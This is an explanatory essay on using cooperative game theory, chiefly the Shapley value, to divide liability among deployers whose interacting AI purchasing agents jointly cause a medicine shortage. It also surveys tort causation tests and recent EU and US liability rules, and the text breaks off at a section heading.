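# Dividing liability among AI deployers whose systems interact: cooperative cost allocation and its limits

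## What is being divided when several AI deployers cause one harm?

Apportionment is the division of one harm, or its cost, among those responsible. Courts apportion harm when several firms poison the same river, or when a surgeon worsens an injury that a careless driver caused. A newer version of the problem arises when different organisations run AI systems that interact, and an outsider suffers a larger loss than any one of those organisations would have caused alone. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can produce together and how their members might share the result, offers a way to calculate the division. Economists have long used it to share the cost of dams and runways, and a few writers have recently applied it to liability for harm.

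The parties to the division are deployers. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system and is responsible for what the system does. The EU's AI Act uses the word in nearly the same sense. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as any individual or organisation, public or private, that has authority over an AI system and uses it for more than private purposes. The Act distinguishes the deployer from the provider, which develops a system (or has someone develop it) and puts it on the market under its own name. For example, when a hospital group licenses purchasing software, the hospital group is the deployer and the company that sells the licence is the provider.

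Deployers increasingly use agents. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, describes these as systems that assess goals, plan workflows and act on their own, and that interact with people or other agents. At an event in Parliament, reported in the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority, one of the four regulators, said that consumer and competition law still apply and that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do.

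That principle works well enough when one agent does one wrong thing, but it helps less when several agents each do what their deployers set them up to do and the combination causes harm. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) says, "Individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems." *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns of harmful collective behaviour that may not be predictable from the known properties of each agent. It adds that accountability is hard to trace in large systems of agents because of the "problem of many hands". The AI Act mentions interaction between AI systems in its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, but that definition covers only use outside a system's intended purpose, so it leaves out the awkward case in which every system is used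 as intended.

### Two purchasing agents and one shortage

In a hypothetical case, deployers A and B each run an agent that orders a scarce medicine for hospitals. Each agent can order cautiously, staying close to current need, or aggressively, buying ahead of need to secure stock. Aggressive ordering leaves other buyers short, and when both agents do it, each depletes the supply that the other's hospitals also depend on. The resulting harm, in millions of dollars, is as follows.

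| | B cautious | B aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 0 | 4 |
| **A aggressive** | 2 | 12 |

Both agents in fact ordered aggressively, so the harm is 12. Neither malfunctioned.

A's lawyer can argue that aggressive ordering by A alone does 2 million of harm, so A should pay 2 million and B the other 10 million. B's lawyer can use the same argument: B alone does 4 million, so A should pay 8 million. If each deployer pays only for the harm it would have done alone, the victims recover 6 million and nobody is liable for the remaining 6 million. If each instead pays for all the harm that would have been avoided had it been cautious, A owes 8 million and B owes 10 million, a total of 18 million for a harm of 12 million. Both totals differ from 12 million because of the same 6 million of harm, which arises only from the interaction. Inspecting either agent's purchases won't reveal which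 of those dollars are A's.

### Why a dam looks like a model

Economists recognise this problem. *Cost Allocation* (Young 1985) deals with cases in which the parties must cover a cost exactly, with no profit or deficit, and there is no objective basis for attributing it directly to one product or service. Its leading example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American public body that built a system of dams in the 1930s for navigation, flood control and electric power. On the Authority's figures, works for navigation alone would have cost about $163.5 million, for flood control alone $140.8 million, and for power alone $250.1 million. Works for all three together cost $412.6 million, against $554.4 million for three separate schemes. Nobody can identify which concrete in the finished dam belongs to navigation, but engineers can estimate what each purpose, and each pair of purposes, would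 have cost without the others, and use those estimates to divide the actual cost.

Cooperative game theory expresses that list of estimates as a characteristic function, written v(S), which gives a number for each coalition S. A coalition is any group of the parties, from none of them to all of them, and the word doesn't imply that they agreed or conspired. In the dam problem, the number is the least cost of serving the purposes in S. For liability, it is the harm counted against the deployers in S. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016), which is about ordinary wrongdoers rather than AI, calls this number the potential damage, meaning the damage the members of S would have caused together without the contribution of the others.

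"Without the others" needs a definite meaning before anyone can fill in the numbers. The baseline is the conduct assumed for deployers outside the coalition in place of what they did. *MACIE*, a method for explaining the joint behaviour of AI agents, makes this assumption explicit: in *MACIE* (2025), v(S) is the outcome when the agents in S follow the policies they have learned while all the others follow a fixed baseline policy. With caution as the baseline, the medicine example has four values:

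- v(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty coalition and both deployers are cautious
- v({A}) = 2, with A as it was and B cautious
- v({B}) = 4, with B as it was and A cautious
- v({A, B}) = 12, with both as they were

The values 2 and 4 are the standalone harms of A and B. A deployer's standalone harm is the harm counted against it when only its own conduct is held as it was. The value for the empty coalition, v(∅), is the baseline harm. The attributable harm is the actual harm minus the baseline harm, and the shares must add up to this amount. Textbooks usually set v(∅) to zero by convention, but for a harm this assumption may be false, since a shortage may hurt some patients however carefully everyone orders. In the example, the baseline harm is zero, so the attributable harm is the full 12.

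### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known way of dividing such a total. His method starts from the baseline, with every deployer cautious, then switches the deployers one at a time to what they really did and assigns each one the harm that its switch adds. Because that amount depends on the order of the switches, each deployer's share, called its Shapley value, is the average over every possible order.

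| Order | Harm added by A | Harm added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 2 − 0 = 2 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| B first, then A | 12 − 4 = 8 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| **Average** | **5** | **7** |

So A's share is 5 and B's is 7. The orders are a device of calculation and carry no claim about whose agent placed its order first. For any number n of deployers, the share of deployer i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

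where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of deployers in S. The second bracket is the harm that i adds when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two deployers there are only two orders, so both fractions are one half, and A's share is ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (12 − 4) = 5.

Averaging over imaginary queues is less arbitrary than it may look, because it is the only method that meets four conditions, which Neyman (1989) lists in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*. Efficiency, which here is unrelated to economic efficiency, means that the shares add up to the whole amount, so victims are neither underpaid nor overpaid. Symmetry means that two deployers that add the same harm to every coalition bear the same share. Under the null player condition, a deployer that adds no harm to any coalition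 pays nothing, as with a third hospital chain whose agent bought from an entirely separate supplier. Additivity means that when a harm includes several losses, such as the price of emergency purchases and the cost of delayed treatment, dividing each loss separately and adding up the results gives the same shares as dividing the total.

These conditions are enough to produce the 5 and the 7 without any queue. The harm can be split into three parts: 2 that occurs whenever A is aggressive, 4 that occurs whenever B is, and 6 that occurs only when both are. B is a null player in the 2, so A bears all of it, and for the same reason B bears all of the 4. Either deployer could have prevented the remaining 6 by being cautious, so their positions are identical and, by symmetry, each bears 3. Additivity allows these shares to be summed, which gives 2 + 3 = 5 for A and 4 + 3 = 7 for B. Young gives the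 general proof, which likewise breaks any characteristic function into simple pieces of this sort.

Dividing the whole 12 in proportion to the harm each deployer would cause alone, instead of splitting the 6 evenly, would violate additivity, because what each owes would depend on how the victims divide their claims. B alone would do twice as much harm as A alone, so this intuitive rule charges A 4 and B 8 if the victims bring a single claim. Suppose they bring two claims instead. One is for the loss of 2 that A's conduct causes whatever B does. The other is for everything else, which is 4 if only B is aggressive, 10 if both are, and nothing if only A is. Under the proportional rule, A pays all of the first claim and B pays all of the second, so A owes 2 and B owes 10. Splitting the claim therefore shifts two million dollars of liability from A to B. Under the Shapley value, A owes 5 either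 way.

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, call the Shapley value's axioms "in line with fundamental principles of tort law", the law under which people recover for wrongs done to them. This is easy to accept for efficiency and the null player condition. Additivity is more an accounting principle than a legal one, and symmetry holds only if nothing but the harm is considered, whereas courts also consider other factors. Still, the Shapley value recurs in work on liability. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) models losses that spread through a network and gives more weight to parties that are on many of the paths along which someone could have stopped the loss. These weights are the Shapley value of a related game.

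Most people would immediately see the Shapley value as a fair way to divide the cost of an airport runway. A runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves all the smaller ones. Every landing shares equally in the cost of the runway that the smallest aircraft would need, every landing except those of the smallest type shares equally in the cost of the next extension, and so on. Young reproduces figures for Birmingham airport in 1968–69. A runway for the Boeing 707 cost less than twice as much a year as one for the small Fokker Friendship, but the 707's Shapley charge per landing is about 33 times higher, because the 707 landed only 22 times that year and no other type needed the last stretch.

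### Where harms part company with costs

Alongside the Shapley value, the cost-sharing tradition uses the core to test whether a division is acceptable at all. A division is in the core if no coalition pays more than its standalone figure, which is its standalone cost in a water project or the harm v(S) in a liability case. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, explain the test with three imaginary towns that could build separate waterworks for $6.5 million, $4.2 million and $1.5 million, or a common one for $10.6 million. If they split the common bill by population, the largest town pays $7.07 million, more than its own waterworks would cost, so it has good reason to pull out. Under a division in the core, no town or pair of towns could save money by leaving.

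The medicine example fails the same test. A may pay at most 2 and B at most 4, but together they must pay 12, so the core is empty. This happens because a combined harm, unlike a joint cost, can exceed the sum of the separate amounts. Young and colleagues point out that serving two groups together can never cost more than serving them apart, because building two separate systems is always an option. Once deployers' agents have collided in a market, the deployers cannot choose two separate shortages costing 2 and 4 instead.

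Ferey and Dehez deal with this by reversing the inequality. In their liability games, every wrongdoer or group of wrongdoers should pay at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage its participation added. In the medicine example, A should pay between 2 and 8 and B between 4 and 10. The divisions of the damage that meet these limits form the liability core, which contains the Shapley shares of 5 and 7, the midpoints of the two ranges. The reversal suits liability because a deployer that has already done harm can't leave the way a town might leave a scheme that charged it too much. The minimum payment keeps the other deployers from paying for damage that this one would have caused anyway.

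The reversed test can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose that either agent's aggressive ordering alone would have produced the whole 12, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The test would then require each deployer to pay at least 12, but there is only 12 to divide. The Shapley value still gives 6 each. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez use such cases to show that a party can contribute to a harm without being necessary to it.

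Young and colleagues concluded that no one cost-sharing method is best after trying seven on a real water scheme for 18 municipalities in southern Sweden, which they combined into six groups. Under the Shapley value, three neighbouring groups would have paid 430,000 kronor more than for a system of their own, so the allocation fell outside the core. The nucleolus, a method that picks out a central point of the core, avoided this problem, but it lowered one group's bill when the total cost rose by 4 million kronor. Young later proved that with five or more parties, no method can both stay in the core whenever the core is not empty and guarantee that a party's bill never falls when a coalition it belongs to becomes more expensive. The Shapley value gives that guarantee, which seems the more important of the two properties for liability, since few judges would want to justify a deployer owing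 less after its conduct turned out to be more harmful.

### A share of harm is not yet a debt

The figures of 5 and 7 measure contributions to the harm, but a court would have to consider other things, most obviously fault, before deciding what each party owes. A may have ignored a regulator's warning about stockpiling while B followed the guidance at the time. Ferey and Dehez connect this to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an American legal guide that apportions first by causation and then by responsibility. The mathematical counterpart they use is the weighted Shapley value, which drops the symmetry requirement and lets a judge attach a weight to each party. In the medicine example, the weights would affect only the 6 million that comes from the interaction. If the court held A twice as blameworthy as B, A would bear 4 of the 6 and B would bear 2, for totals of 6 each. Even if the court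 put all the blame on A, A would pay no more than 8, because B would have caused 4 by itself.

The table's numbers are harder to prove than they look. Only the 12 describes a shortage that happened. The 2, the 4 and the 0 are hypothetical, and someone has to establish them from order logs, stock records and a model of how the market would have behaved. Dam builders have a milder form of the same problem, since an engineer can estimate the cost of a dam that nobody builds. Even so, Young calls a detailed account of one Japanese reservoir project, with all its special rules and assumptions, a "sobering antidote" to theory that takes the data for granted.

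A deployer may also be unable to pay its share. If B owes 7 and has only 3, someone else must bear the remaining 4. Under joint and several liability, the victim may recover the whole loss from any one responsible party, which may then claim from the others. A therefore bears the shortfall, because it pays the victims 12, recovers only 3 from B and ends up 9 out of pocket. Ferey and Dehez see the Shapley value as a useful benchmark for what a party that has paid in full may claim from the rest, but the benchmark doesn't help that party recover money the others don't have. *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, a laboratory experiment on harms that two firms cause jointly, found that firms with limited means also spend too little on reducing the harm.

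A court could in principle deal with all of these matters after it has the shares, but it cannot calculate the shares without a baseline. Both the standalone harms and the zero from which the count begins assume that a deployer outside the coalition would have ordered cautiously. In the dam problem, the need for such an assumption is easy to miss, because leaving out navigation simply means building no locks. But hospitals need their medicine, so an agent that does not order aggressively must do something else. Cautious ordering is an attractive baseline because it produces no harm, but A's and B's contracts may have allowed aggressive ordering, and every other buyer in the market may have been doing it. If the baseline for B had been aggressive ordering, the harm counted against A alone would have been 12 instead of 2. The choice of caution as the baseline therefore needs a justification.

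## How do existing liability rules divide a harm with several causes?

To divide a harm among several wrongdoers, courts usually begin by asking who caused it, and the standard tool is the but-for test. Under this test, a defendant is a cause of whatever part of the harm would not have occurred if that defendant had behaved properly and everyone else had acted as they did.

In the medicine example, this calculation charges A 8 million and B 10 million, or 18 million in all for a harm of 12 million, because it counts the 6 million from the interaction twice. Each figure is correct on its own, since either deployer could have prevented that 6 million. But the test considers each defendant separately, so the amounts need not add up to the total harm.

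These figures also use a different comparison from the standalone harms of 2 and 4. The but-for test keeps the other deployer's actual conduct, while a standalone harm replaces that conduct with the baseline. A's lawyer can therefore say that A caused 2, the victims' lawyer can say that A caused 8, and both calculations are correct.

### Harms with more causes than they need

The but-for test identifies too few causes when a harm has more causes than were needed to produce it. Ferey and Dehez take an example from the *Restatement*. Three people, acting independently, lean on a car parked at the top of a mountain. One push would not move it past the kerb, but any two would, and the car goes over. The car would still have been destroyed if any one of them had not pushed, so none of the three pushes counts as a but-for cause.

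The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative to the but-for test called the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A party's conduct is a cause if some set of conditions was enough to produce the harm and would not have been enough without that conduct. The first person's push passes, because the first and second pushes were enough together and the second alone was not. The same reasoning applies to the other two people. In game-theoretic terms, the but-for test measures only what a party adds to the coalition of everybody, while the NESS test is met if the party makes the difference in any coalition, including a smaller one.

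The NESS test identifies causes but doesn't rank them. Ferey and Dehez show this with a bridge that collapses under 16 units of weight. A train weighing 10 crosses it after three people have separately left loads of 6, 3 and 3. With the train on the bridge, the load of 6 was enough to cause the collapse and the loads of 3 were enough only together, yet all three loads pass the test. In another of their cases, three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a fish pond, where anything above 75 kills the fish. All three firms pass the test here too. The Shapley value ranks the causes in both cases.

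| Case | But-for causes | NESS causes | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: three equal pushes, any two enough | none | all three | 1/3 each |
| Bridge: loads of 6, 3 and 3 | none | all three | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Pond: 50, 30 and 30 units | first firm only | all three | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The heavy load in the bridge case and the first firm in the pond case have equal average contributions, and the two cases produce the same shares. The but-for test, however, clears the owner of the heavy load because the harm would have happened without it, even though the load could have caused the harm alone. The test singles out the first firm, which could not have caused the harm alone, because the other firms needed its contribution to cause any harm.

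The *Restatement* takes no position on whether a court may split one party's conduct and count only part of it toward a set of causes sufficient for the harm. The question could easily arise in a market with a dominant deployer. Suppose A's agent alone bought enough to empty the shelves, and B's agent bought a small additional amount. B's purchases would be necessary only to a set that included just part of A's purchases.

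The original medicine example has no spare causes, so the two tests agree that both deployers caused the harm. Neither test determines how to divide the 6 million in harm that would not have occurred without both of them.

### Shares of fault, and who bears a missing share

Under comparative fault, a judge or jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame, and each party pays that percentage of the damages. If a jury puts 80% of the fault on A, A owes 9.6 million and B owes 2.4 million. That is hard to defend, since B would have caused 4 million in harm even if A had been cautious. The *Restatement*'s two-step method instead applies the percentages only to the 6 million from the interaction, so A owes 6.8 million and B owes 5.2 million. The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code, presume equal shares among likely contributors when none of them caused the whole damage or any identifiable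 part of it. For the 6 million, that would mean 3 million each, the same split as the Shapley value.

The victim's own fault can also limit compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes comparative negligence, which reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, from contributory negligence, which bars the claim if the victim was even slightly at fault. If the hospitals that ran short were 10% at fault because they kept no reserve, they would recover 10.8 under the first rule and nothing under the second.

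A separate set of rules determines how much the victims may collect from each party. Joint and several liability lets them collect all 12 from A, which must then seek contribution from B for anything it paid beyond its own share. Under several-only liability, each deployer owes only its own share. The two regimes produce the same final payments when everyone can pay, but not in the earlier case where the Shapley shares are 5 and 7 and B has only 3.

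| Rule | A ends up paying | B ends up paying | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Joint and several | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Joint and several only for a party with at least 51% of the fault | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The last rule is one of the compromises that American states have adopted. If the court treats the Shapley shares as shares of fault, A has 42% and remains only severally liable, so it owes no more than its own share. B exceeds the threshold and is liable for the full harm, but the victims can recover little from B because it has only 3.

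When one of three or more deployers is insolvent, courts must also divide its share among the rest. Nguyen and colleagues found that modern American law mostly divides it in proportion to fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, two solvent parties with 10% and 40% of the fault had to pay 20% and 80% of the bill.

A contribution claim still requires some measure of each party's share, and lawyers often suggest measures that are easy to look up. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* applies the Shapley value to firms that fixed prices together and compares the results with divisions by sales, profits and head count. These simpler divisions mostly differ from the Shapley shares. Market share would be just as tempting a measure for A and B, but it may be unrelated to the 2, the 4 or the 6.

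### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, will cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date set by a correction in May. Member states have until 9 December to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive treats software as a product. If two or more "economic operators" are liable for the same damage, a victim can hold them jointly and severally liable, and an operator that has paid may pursue the others under national law. An operator cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party's conduct also contributed. The directive contains no formula for dividing liability among the operators, so each country decides how to set their shares.

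It would also not cover much of the medicine example. Economic operators are manufacturers, importers, distributors and similar suppliers. A hospital group that only uses licensed software is not one of them, though it may count as a manufacturer if it develops the software for its own use or substantially modifies it. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data outside professional use. A patient injured by the shortage might qualify, but a hospital that paid emergency prices would not.

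The patient would also have to show a defect, and neither agent malfunctioned. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how other products that people can be expected to use together with it could foreseeably affect it. This could help a claimant when one company's agent plugs into another's, but it is doubtful whether two rival buying agents drawing on the same stock are being used "together" in this sense.

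A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have affected deployers more directly by making it easier to prove fault and causation in claims over harm involving AI. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. National tort law therefore still governs claims that a deployer used a system carelessly.

In the United States, state law largely governs how damages are divided, and recent AI statutes change only parts of it. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that rejecting that excuse does not settle how to allocate responsibility. Under such a rule, A could still blame B, though not its own agent.

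The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's earlier AI Act with rules for automated tools that materially influence decisions about consumers in fields such as employment, lending and health care. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. In discrimination claims over these decisions, the law divides liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. It creates no joint and several liability beyond existing law, and it voids contracts that would shift liability for a party's own discriminatory use of the tools to someone else, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*.

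The Colorado rule divides fault between the company that made a tool and the company that used it. The cases in Yao's paper similarly involve one agent, its user and its developer. A and B, however, used separate tools and had no contract with each other. American law can hold people liable for each other's wrongs when they act on a common design or knowingly assist one another, but A and B did neither. Their liability would depend on the ordinary rules of negligence and contribution in whichever state heard the case.

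### What mock jurors did with the machine's share

In many American trials, a jury assigns the percentages of fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested how jurors might do this when generative AI is involved. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and gave each person two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and a deletion of business data. The parties were a victim, a deployer that ran the AI service, and a user who prompted it.

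In the first of the experiment's three phases, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, participants learned two liability rules and repeated the division while a calculator showed what each party might have to pay.

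About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case, producing 97 individual verdicts that assigned it some fault. How to interpret the second division of fault, made without the AI, depends on the benchmark. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer should answer for its AI, the second division should be 10% for the victim, 55% for the deployer and 35% for the user. If the AI's share should be dropped and the others scaled up proportionally, the shares should be about 12%, 47% and 41%. The participant chose 25%, 30% and 45%, so the deployer's share fell from 40% to 30%.

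Blame moved from the AI to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%) by the first measure, and in 26 of the 95 verdicts where the calculation was possible (27%) by the second. The lower figure is safer to rely on because the higher one includes participants who merely kept everyone's proportions the same. The higher figure also depends on the assumption that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's share, a position that Nguyen and colleagues describe without fully endorsing.

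From these results they argue for joint and several liability among parties that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause an indivisible harm. Users usually have less money than deployers, so the victim may never collect any share of the damages that shifts from the machine to the user. Joint and several liability would let the victim collect that share from the deployer. It would not help with blame assigned to the victim, which alone accounted for 23 of the 97 verdicts.

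The last phase tested a common worry about this remedy, that jurors who know 1% of fault makes a rich company liable for everything might assign that 1% without grounds. Learning about joint and several liability raised the share of verdicts that assigned the deployer some fault by only an estimated 0.6 percentage points. The range of uncertainty runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5, so the study rules out a large shift but not a modest one.

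Nguyen and colleagues take most seriously the objection that joint and several liability could keep small firms from deploying AI at all, for fear of the bills. A company with a small share of the fault can owe the whole sum because the other defendants have no money. If A in the medicine example had assets of 6, it could pay its own share of 5, but B's insolvency would leave it with a bill of 9 and bankrupt it. Nguyen and colleagues reply that the stronger incentive to prevent and insure against harm is worth some delay in deployment. They measured neither the incentive nor the delay in their experiment, so the reply is a judgement about policy.

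Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product may agree by contract not to reclaim damages from that company, but the victim can still sue the company directly. A 51% threshold would protect small deployers more broadly but would leave victims with the unpaid share.

The proposal also depends on fault, as negligence law does. If a court found that A and B had both ordered with reasonable care, joint and several liability would not apply, and the victims would bear the 12.

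### Apportioning fault without records

Even when the rule for dividing liability is settled, a court needs evidence of what happened. Anita Srinivasan argues in a blog post that most systems combining agents from different companies do not keep the necessary records. One company's agent may pass a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, without anyone having chosen the combination. Unless someone has logged the instructions and data passed at each handoff, the victim cannot show which agent went wrong, and the court "has no evidentiary basis for apportioning fault". She proposes compulsory logs of every handoff, verifiable identities for agents, and legislation on how courts should allocate liability among the companies. Yao similarly treats the log of an interaction as the main evidence of where an agent departed from its authorised task.

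Colorado's new law requires deployers to keep compliance records, such as version numbers and software change logs, for at least three years, but these records don't have to show the messages agents send each other.

Handoff logs would help with delegation but much less with A and B, whose agents never exchanged a message but interacted through a supplier's dwindling stock. Even complete records of that interaction would establish only the 12.

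Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, suggest putting the burden of missing information on the defendants by presuming that everyone involved in a complex technology is liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. They accept that this may discourage innovation. The EU directive has a narrower presumption for defective products. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Such presumptions help a victim to win, but once both A and B are liable, the presumptions provide no basis for preferring 5 and 7 to any other division.

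### Liability as a cooperative game

Cooperative models address cases that the presumptions do not settle. Dehez and Ferey show that one can infer the weights behind any division of a joint harm that lies within the liability core. If a court ordered A to pay 4 million and B to pay 8 million, A would bear 2 million of the 6 million that came from the interaction, so the court would in effect have given A one third of the responsibility for it.

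Their most detailed model, which Ferey and Dehez develop for lawyers, covers harms that happen in sequence. The first wrongdoer causes damage d₁, the second aggravates it by d₂, the third by d₃, and none of the later damage would have occurred without the earlier wrongs. The Shapley value then gives

- first wrongdoer: d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3
- second wrongdoer: d₂/2 + d₃/3
- third wrongdoer: d₃/3

Each additional part of the damage depended on the actions of every party up to that point, so those parties share it equally. No party pays for damage that was complete before it acted.

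The order of events can reverse the result in the medicine example. Suppose A's agent buys first and causes 2 million of harm. B's agent, which reacts only to rising prices, then starts hoarding and adds 10 million. The total is still 12 million, but B alone would now have caused nothing, because there would have been no price rise to react to. A pays 2 + 5 = 7 million and B pays 5 million, whereas the original shares were 5 million and 7 million. If a third deployer's agent then joined the rush and added another 3 million, each of the three would bear 1 million of it.

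*Sharing the cost of hazardous transportation networks and the Priority Shapley value* (Béal, Navarro-Ramos and colleagues, 2023) bases another model, for the transport of hazardous waste, on the American Superfund law, which makes polluters jointly and severally liable for cleaning up contaminated sites. A polluter that has paid can claim contribution from the others, and courts divide the cost using factors such as the amount of waste, its toxicity and the care each party took. The shares of missing or bankrupt polluters, known as orphan shares, are often large.

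The model concerns the cost of maintaining a network of roads that all lead to one treatment plant. The cost of each stretch rises with the total waste that passes over it. The authors' "Liability rule" divides that cost level by level. It first charges for a situation in which every firm using the stretch ships one load, then for the increase when every firm that has a second load ships it, and so on. For one stretch of road with cost function C, a firm's charge at level k is

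[ C(Σ min(wⱼ, k)) − C(Σ min(wⱼ, k − 1)) ] / n(k)

where wⱼ is the number of loads that firm j ships, the sums run over all firms using the stretch, and n(k) is the number of those firms with at least k loads. A firm with fewer than k loads pays nothing at that level, and no firm pays for a road it does not use.

Suppose a small firm ships one load and a large firm ships three along the same road, and the total cost of one, two, three and four loads is 1, 4, 7 and 12. Under the Liability rule, the firms split the first 4 equally and the large firm pays the remaining 8, so the small firm pays 2 and the large firm pays 10. The ordinary Shapley value would charge them 3 and 9, because the small firm comes last in half of the orders and bears the increase from 7 to 12. The Liability rule matches a modified Shapley value that excludes orders in which one firm gets ahead of the others. It also collects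 the charge for later loads in instalments, starting with a firm's first load, so some of the money has already been collected if the firm fails. A small deployer might well prefer this rule, since it would not pay for the steepest increase in harm when a more aggressive rival caused it.

If every firm ships one load along a single road, the Liability rule gives the same formula as the one for sequential harm, with the cost of each successive stretch of road replacing d₁, d₂ and d₃.

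Both approaches also assume that it is clear what would happen if a party were absent. Béal and colleagues take the cost functions as given, and a firm that stays out ships nothing, so the cost of any group's waste follows from that group's own loads. Ferey and Dehez define v(S) as the harm that would have occurred if the parties outside S "had not acted tortiously". For someone who leaned on a car, that clearly means not leaning on it. In the sequential model, they assume that the damage from each step is known, and they chose successive injuries partly because the hypothetical harms are easier to establish than when the parties act simultaneously.

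In the original example, A and B did act simultaneously, and B's agent could have acted "not tortiously" by buying a week's supply, a month's supply or nothing at all. The harm counted against A alone may be different in each case.

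## Why does an interacting deployer have no single standalone harm?

A's standalone harm in the medicine example is 2 million only if B would otherwise have ordered cautiously. Every entry in the characteristic function except v({A, B}) contains a supposition of this kind:

v(S) = H(a, b)

H is the harm that results from everyone's conduct, a is what the members of S actually did, and b is the baseline conduct of the deployers outside S.

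If A and B did not interact, A's bill would not depend on what we assume about B. Aggressive ordering by A would add, say, 2 to the harm whatever B did, so A would add 2 in every order of counting. In the example, however, A adds 2 if B is cautious and 8 if B is aggressive, so any claim about what A did "alone" assumes something about how B behaved.

Economists faced the same difficulty with cross-border pollution, where the gains to a group of cooperating countries depend on what the other countries emit. *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (Chander and Tulkens, 1997) calls the behaviour of non-members "a disputed issue" of long standing.

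The amount in dispute can equal the entire liability. Suppose that A and B could also have switched their agents off. Hospitals would still have needed the medicine, so the harm would have been 11 with both agents off, 9 with A aggressive and B off, and 8 with B aggressive and A off. The table shows the results for the same shortage under several assumptions about outsiders. In every row, v({A, B}) is 12 because that is the harm that actually occurred.

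| Assumed conduct of outsiders | v(∅) | v({A}) | v({B}) | Attributable harm | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, as a rule prescribes | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Switched off | 11 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whatever prevents the most harm | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| The worst that the rules allow | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested, if aggression always pays | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
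| Self-interested, if aggression pays only against an aggressive rival | 0 or 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 or 0 | 6 or 0 | 6 or 0 |

### Absent outsiders

The most literal reading of "without the others" is that the other deployers are absent, and this reading suits many joint-cost problems. *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (Atay and Trudeau, 2026) includes absence in its general model by giving every agent a null action, the option to stay inactive. An analyst who uses this baseline doesn't have to judge how a deployer ought to behave, and could estimate the effects by disconnecting one agent in a simulation.

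The medicine example is difficult because the agents do useful work. With both agents off, neither hospital group gets its supplies, and the harm is 11. When A's agent starts ordering, even aggressively, it supplies A's patients, and the harm falls to 9.

| Order | Harm added by A | Harm added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 9 − 11 = −2 | 12 − 9 = 3 |
| B first, then A | 12 − 8 = 4 | 8 − 11 = −3 |
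| **Average** | **1** | **0** |

B is not a null player, but it pays nothing because its agent raises the harm by 3 in one order and lowers it by 3 in the other. A share can even be negative. If the harm with only B's agent running had been 6 instead of 8, A would owe 2 million and B would owe −1 million, so A would pay 1 million to the victims and 1 million to B.

These figures offset the patients each deployer harmed against the patients it supplied. This is a poor way to calculate damages, since a surgeon who carelessly injures one patient can't owe less for having saved another. It may still be a fair way to judge whether hospitals should use purchasing agents at all.

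In some settings, a party cannot be absent. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, point out that a car in traffic cannot choose not to act, because standing still also affects everyone's safety. Purchasing is similar. If B's agent went down, B's staff would presumably start ordering by phone, and they might well order cautiously. So "B switched off" could mean a shortage as bad as the one in the table, or hardly any shortage.

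### A prescribed default

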